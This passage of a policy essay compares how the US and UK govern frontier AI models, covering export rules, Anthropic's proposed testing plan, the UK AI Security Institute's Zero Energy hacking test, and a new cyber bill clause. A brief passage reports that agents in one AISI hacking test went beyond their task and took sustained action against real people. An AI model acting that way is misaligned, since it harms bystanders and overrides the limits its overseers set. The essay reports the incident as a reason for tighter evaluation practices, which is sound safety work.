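The Commerce Department has more experience with licences for AI chips. These also involve decisions about particular exporters and customers, but the department usually starts with a published rule that describes the chips and destinations it covers. A company can work out in advance whether it needs a licence, even if it can't predict whether it will get one.

A January 2025 rule under President Biden would have capped chip exports to many countries and created a control category for the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, saying it "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review notes. The repeal removed a burdensome framework, but it also left officials with no general rule for models and more discretion over a single developer. When they wanted to control two models a year later, they wrote to one company.

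The administration has since returned to general rules for chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It closes a gap that had let Chinese laboratories use American chips abroad. Officials will still decide individual applications, but the rule applies to a category of customers rather than to one developer.

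### Steering without a dedicated statute

The summer's events suggest that a government without a frontier AI statute may rely more on informal pressure. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials asked Anthropic to pause its release before sending the June letter, and that the company refused. Two weeks after the letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government" on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, another developer said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

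That developer may have agreed with the officials about the danger, but a request is harder to refuse two weeks after the government has shut down a competitor's product. Because the developer consented, there was no order to appeal and no written reasons for a court to review.

The lack of a law does not fully explain this, since Lutnick's letter relied on a 2018 statute. Congress had written that statute for exports rather than for the safety of AI models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's broader argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it.

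A dedicated statute would not end informal pressure either. An official with the power to block Heron next month can use it to extract a promise from Calder today. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That clause might not have stopped the June letter, which cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Congress could close the gap by applying the same procedure to any order that takes a model off the market for security reasons, and by requiring officials to record requests to delay a release.

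### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Anthropic responded to the June order by saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

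In November, Amodei proposed a fuller plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could stop training it considered too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

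The plan combines both philosophies. The tests and the waiting period could be general rules, while the power to stop training would require an official to judge a model before it exists. A legal waiting period would let American developers slow down together without an agreement that might break competition law.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge has some basis, because Anthropic can afford tests and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer, and its staff would be better placed to explain to Congress which tests are sensible. A compulsory wait between generations, like other limits on the rate of progress, would also tend to keep the leading companies ahead.

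But a rule is not necessarily bad because a company would benefit from it, and Anthropic would bear the costs too. As with other minimum standards, Congress could reduce Anthropic's advantage by publishing the tests and applying them only to dangerous models. The charge of regulatory capture applies at least as well to the White House's testing framework, because the largest developers can read its terms and their smaller competitors cannot.

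## United Kingdom: expert testing without a frontier AI law

Britain, like the United States, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, but it publishes more about the results. More than 100 specialists at its AI Security Institute (AISI) study what the models can do, but they have no legal power to act on their findings. Ministers relied on this arrangement until the autumn of 2026, when they used a bill on the cybersecurity of essential services to ask Parliament for powers over AI developers.

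### Principles for existing regulators

In a 2023 white paper, the Conservative government set out five principles for AI: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles had no legal force, and existing regulators were to apply them in their own fields. The medicines regulator would deal with diagnostic software, for example, and the financial regulator with credit scoring. The aim, according to Wiggin's *AI Governance*, was to avoid "unnecessary blanket rules".

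This is the loosest form of framework-setting, since each regulator decides what a principle as broad as fairness requires. It also leaves a gap in the oversight of frontier models. No regulator had the job of judging Heron before release, because each oversees a particular field, such as medicines or lending, and Heron fell into none of them.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the government said it would legislate only if existing safeguards were inadequate, voluntary measures unreliable and existing legal powers insufficient, and if ministers had a targeted remedy. The order of these conditions is sensible, but ministers would decide for themselves whether each was met, and they named no evidence that would settle any of them. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It won that year's election but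 had not introduced a frontier AI bill two years later.

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no single body coordinates their work. The committee also complained that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses often know less about the risks and can do less to prevent them.

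### Access by agreement

The government founded AISI in 2023 as a research organisation inside a department. It is not a regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

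In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) reported weeks of work with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to the strongest models before their release. The talks took place at a gathering of developers in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. By 12 October, AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

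In return, AISI finds faults that developers may have missed, and its tests make developers' claims more credible. But AISI has a reason not to upset developers, who could respond to a harsh report by withholding their next model. Nothing suggests that AISI has softened its findings, and its December report is unflattering to OpenAI. Still, a statutory right to test models would protect AISI better than its reputation does.

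A government that needs scarce AI expertise will often have to hire people whom developers also want, which creates a further risk of capture. Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, objected in a letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research funder. That funder does not regulate AI, but much of its money goes to AI research.

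### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published its hardest hacking test so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. A US security firm helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The network has separate office, management and research systems and runs software that blocks malicious programs. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report by AISI's cyber team, stresses that nobody planted a way in.

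Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no passwords. AISI told it to recover the scrambled password of the research systems' chief administrator, which an attacker can use in place of the password itself, and gave it no other guidance.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks.

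Several conditions helped the models. AISI switched off their safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. No people or AI systems were watching the network for intruders. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world.

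Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could also have improved the models' results. It is less clear whether the test network was easier or harder to attack than a real one. Unlike most companies' networks, it was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, but forgotten systems often make a real network easier to attack.

The test comes close to one of OpenAI's danger thresholds. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, among other things, the model can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI had already said it could not rule out this rating for Astra. AISI's result gives outsiders a reason, independent of OpenAI's word, to take the rating seriously.

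### What an official could decide from it

Zero Energy is good evidence against the strongest form of the knowledge problem, the claim that a government can never know enough to judge a model. A public body asked a technical question about two frontier models and got a fairly clear answer. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has the power to order a model off the market but few people to evaluate one.

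A licensing official deciding on Heron would also need to know how often attackers get past its safeguards, how much it helps a human criminal, and how it performs against a defended network. AISI did not measure any of these on Zero Energy. A simulated attack also cannot show how much Heron would help defenders.

Mistakes matter more when a decision depends on the test. AISI disclosed the router error and explained its effect, which is enough for research. If a minister had blocked GPT-6.2 Astra because of this test, OpenAI could have argued in court that the government's network was partly open by accident. AISI would probably have had to spend days or weeks repeating the runs before a judge accepted the results.

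Tests also go out of date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that a model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company only in April. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". A test that a model always passes can show that the model has crossed a threshold, but no longer how far it is past it. The remaining differences between the two Astra models are in time and cost, which also matter because more criminals can afford a cheaper attack.

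A general rule that named a particular test in statute would need replacing within months, while case-by-case direction would let an official choose the test after seeing the model. A law could instead require AISI to publish the next test's difficulty and passing mark before any developer submits a model.

Government testing can itself cause harm. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs tests. AISI resumed most of its work at the end of September. Its openness was voluntary, as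 OpenAI's and Anthropic's had been. Hayek's demand that a government obey its own rules suggests that any duty to report such incidents should also cover AISI.

### From a speech to a clause in one week

The attack on Hugging Face put pressure on the voluntary approach. On 4 September, Onwurah asked Narayan whether developers' promises were still enough. Narayan gave much of his answer in a speech and a written statement on 12 October.

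In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared AI with the mills of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little until 1833, when it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. Narayan concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. The history supports him, but for AI, Britain has the expert institution and lacks the law. AISI has many more experts than the 1833 inspectorate, but none of the inspectors' powers to enter a mill, make rules for it and punish its owner.

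Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but announced no frontier AI law. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he said developers should not release a system whose risks they cannot control. This request leaves each developer to decide whether its control is adequate.

Most of the measures in the written statement concerned Britain's own defences. In two trials, government teams had used AI to find and address 1,352 software flaws in 18 departments, and Narayan extended the programme. Officials would also plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. This preparation suits either philosophy, and it helps against foreign models that British rules cannot cover.

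On the law, Narayan said only that the government was "considering" how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could deal better with AI. The bill updates the security duties of organisations that provide essential services, such as energy, water and health care. He mentioned reports of near misses, which would close the kind of gap that left the summer's incidents outside American reporting laws. He promised to consider proposals with members of Parliament, technical experts and the organisations that would have to carry them out.

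The government tabled its amendment seven days later, on 19 October. The bill was already in the House of Lords and had reached the last stage at which peers can make substantial changes. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for the website UnHerd, Smith (2026) expected the debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to examine the clause. The government had reason to hurry, because missing one bill could mean waiting a year or more for the next, but the schedule left very little time for the consultation that Narayan had promised.

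### Whom the clause would cover

The original bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, already let regulators designate "critical suppliers", companies whose failure could disrupt an essential service. The October clause appears to extend this power to AI. Smith writes that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight one, both the model and its developer could count as critical suppliers, wherever the developer is. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to test its own models, and impose sanctions if it refused.

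Unlike a compute or revenue threshold, this criterion depends on who uses the model. It makes sense for a bill about essential services, since a hospital that relies on Heron has a problem if Heron fails. But it is poorly suited to the risk of attack, because Heron can break into a water company that has never bought it. A popular, harmless model might therefore be easier to bring under the clause than a dangerous one that only criminals use.

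Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow. Secondary legislation is the detailed rules that ministers make under an act, and these will presumably have to settle what Calder most needs to know, such as which tests to run, how often, and what happens if Heron does badly.

Smith objects that the clause gives ministers "very broad discretion" with too little democratic scrutiny. She also fears that it will delay Britain's access to foreign models, on which British companies depend. Defenders who get AI tools late stay exposed to software flaws for longer. Three days before her article, someone using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that by one estimate runs on 70% of websites.

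The government defends the clause by pointing to its purpose, which is to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. It argues that ministers need flexible powers because they cannot yet know what the next incident will look like, and that consultation will keep the detailed rules reasonable.

Both sides have a point, but consultation does little to limit ministers' discretion. They can hear Calder's objections and then ignore them. Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation as a whole, and it very rarely rejects any. The clause would be easier to defend if it listed the grounds for an inspection, limited testing to dangers to essential services, and gave developers a quick appeal to a tribunal. None of these limits would require ministers to predict the next incident.

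Smith's evidence on delays is less persuasive. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law can't have caused the British delays. The cause may have been data protection, copyright or commercial priorities. Still, the figures suggest developers will keep a product out of a medium-sized market if entering it is troublesome.

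### The committee's ten gaps

The Commons committee behind *Guardrails for growth* opened its inquiry on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety, and current staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered them the same day, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its report on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in British law and makes recommendations on each of them. Applied to Calder and Heron, they look like this:

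| Gap in British law | What could fill it | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | A published limit on hacking ability | Framework-setting |
| Power to demand access to models | A right for AISI to test Heron | Enforcing a general rule |
| Independent checks on safety claims | An outside audit of Calder's tests | Framework-setting |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | Security standards for laboratories | Framework-setting |
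| Safety evidence before release | A safety case for Heron | Framework-setting, unless an official has to approve it |
| Compulsory incident reports | A deadline and a list of incidents | Framework-setting |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | An order against Heron | Outcome-steering |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Extra conditions before Calder publishes Heron's weights | Either, depending on who judges the conditions |
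| Liability and redress | A right for victims to sue Calder | Framework-setting |
| Protection for whistleblowers | A ban on dismissing them | Framework-setting |

Only the power to halt a model necessarily involves steering outcomes, so a government that distrusted official discretion could adopt most of this agenda. The power to halt also matters most when AISI and Calder disagree about Heron, because better evidence alone won't settle who decides.

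The committee thinks that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide how much risk is acceptable. This is more democratic than letting Calder decide, but Eucken would have worried about ministers who also want Calder to invest in Britain. Parliament could set the limit in general terms and let an independent body apply it.

The committee also describes five approaches, none of which it considers sufficient alone: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention on AI safety. It wants more flexible regulation and a strategy that explains how old and new laws would fit together. These aims are in tension, because the more often officials change a rule, the less a developer can learn from a published strategy.

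Read literally, the duty to prevent harm would work much like strict liability. British workplace law has a milder version, under which employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Alongside this general duty, inspectors can immediately forbid an activity they believe risks serious injury, but they must give reasons. The employer can appeal to a tribunal, though the ban normally stays in force in the meantime.

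This is a promising precedent for frontier AI because the same act contains the general duty, the power to stop and the appeal. But a workplace inspector can often see that a machine lacks a guard, and can draw on long experience of similar accidents. It takes days of testing to show that Heron can break into a network. An AI inspector would have much less evidence and experience to rely on, so a short time limit on each order would be wise.

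The government normally has two months to answer a committee, which gives it until about 18 January 2027.

### An emergency switch or a new authority

In September, some peers called for ministers to have the power to shut down dangerous AI systems, for use only in emergencies (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). This power would interfere with Calder less often than a licensing requirement, because Calder could release Heron without permission.

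But its reach would be limited. A minister could order data centres in Britain to stop running Heron and tell Calder to cut off British customers. If Heron were attacking a British bank from servers in Texas, neither order would stop the attack, and the second might take Heron away from the people defending the bank. Critics of the proposal told Kelly that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. That would give ministers more systems to switch off but wouldn't prevent attacks by foreign ones.

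Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a more general reform in a private member's bill that he reintroduced in March 2025. The bill would have put principles much like those of 2023 into law and created an AI Authority to look for gaps and keep existing regulators consistent. It did not become law. When Holmes opened a debate on AI in June 2026, the government began its reply with the technology's promise for science, productivity and growth (Hansard, 2026).

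Such an authority would address the human rights committee's complaint about coordination. It would do less about Heron, since it would mainly supervise other regulators, none of which is responsible for frontier models. A principles-based regulator for the frontier would instead put a few broad duties directly on the largest developers and use AISI's tests to judge whether they had met them. Schuett and colleagues' advice to start with principles and make them specific later would suit this regulator, because AISI's tests go out of date quickly. Unlike the peers' switch, it could act before an emergency, but developers would be subject to its judgment all the time.

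### British rules for foreign developers

The four questions give different answers for each part of the British position:

| | Testing by agreement | The October clause | A power to halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class or named target? | One model at a time | A class of suppliers, but inspections of one | One model |
| Content fixed in advance? | No binding duties | Largely left to later rules | Only if the law lists the grounds |
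| Official's discretion | Wide over tests, none over release | Wide | Depends on the grounds |
| Conditions or result? | Neither | Mainly conditions | The result |

Although testing by agreement concerns single models, it is therefore not outcome-steering because AISI cannot decide anything for Calder. It isn't really framework-setting either, since Calder has no duty to take part. Ministers could use the October clause to set a framework, by writing the same testing duty for every supplier, or to steer outcomes, by making demands of one developer at a time.

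Most frontier developers are in the United States and China. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American and could move sensitive work elsewhere. Britain can still set conditions for selling to British customers. If Calder ignores them, it can lose at most what it earns in Britain. If that is $300 million a year, Calder will probably accept a test that costs $5 million and delays Heron by a month, costing another $25 million. It would rather leave the British market than redesign Heron for $1 billion, unless other countries wanted the same changes.

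Regulating the buyers is easier. A British water company can't move abroad, and a general rule could forbid it to connect its control systems to any model AISI has not tested. Calder would then have a reason to cooperate even if no British official could enter its offices. Hadfield's registry would use buyers in a similar way. But the rule would protect the water company only from the models it uses, not from an attacker with a copy of an open-weight model.

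Narayan accepted this limit in his speech, saying that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island". Britain plans to make AI a central subject of its G20 presidency in 2027, and the Commons committee is collecting evidence on a global convention. Such an agreement would need a way to check that each country's developers were complying. AISI's experience would help, but AISI would need access to models from the United States and China, which the American and Chinese governments could refuse.
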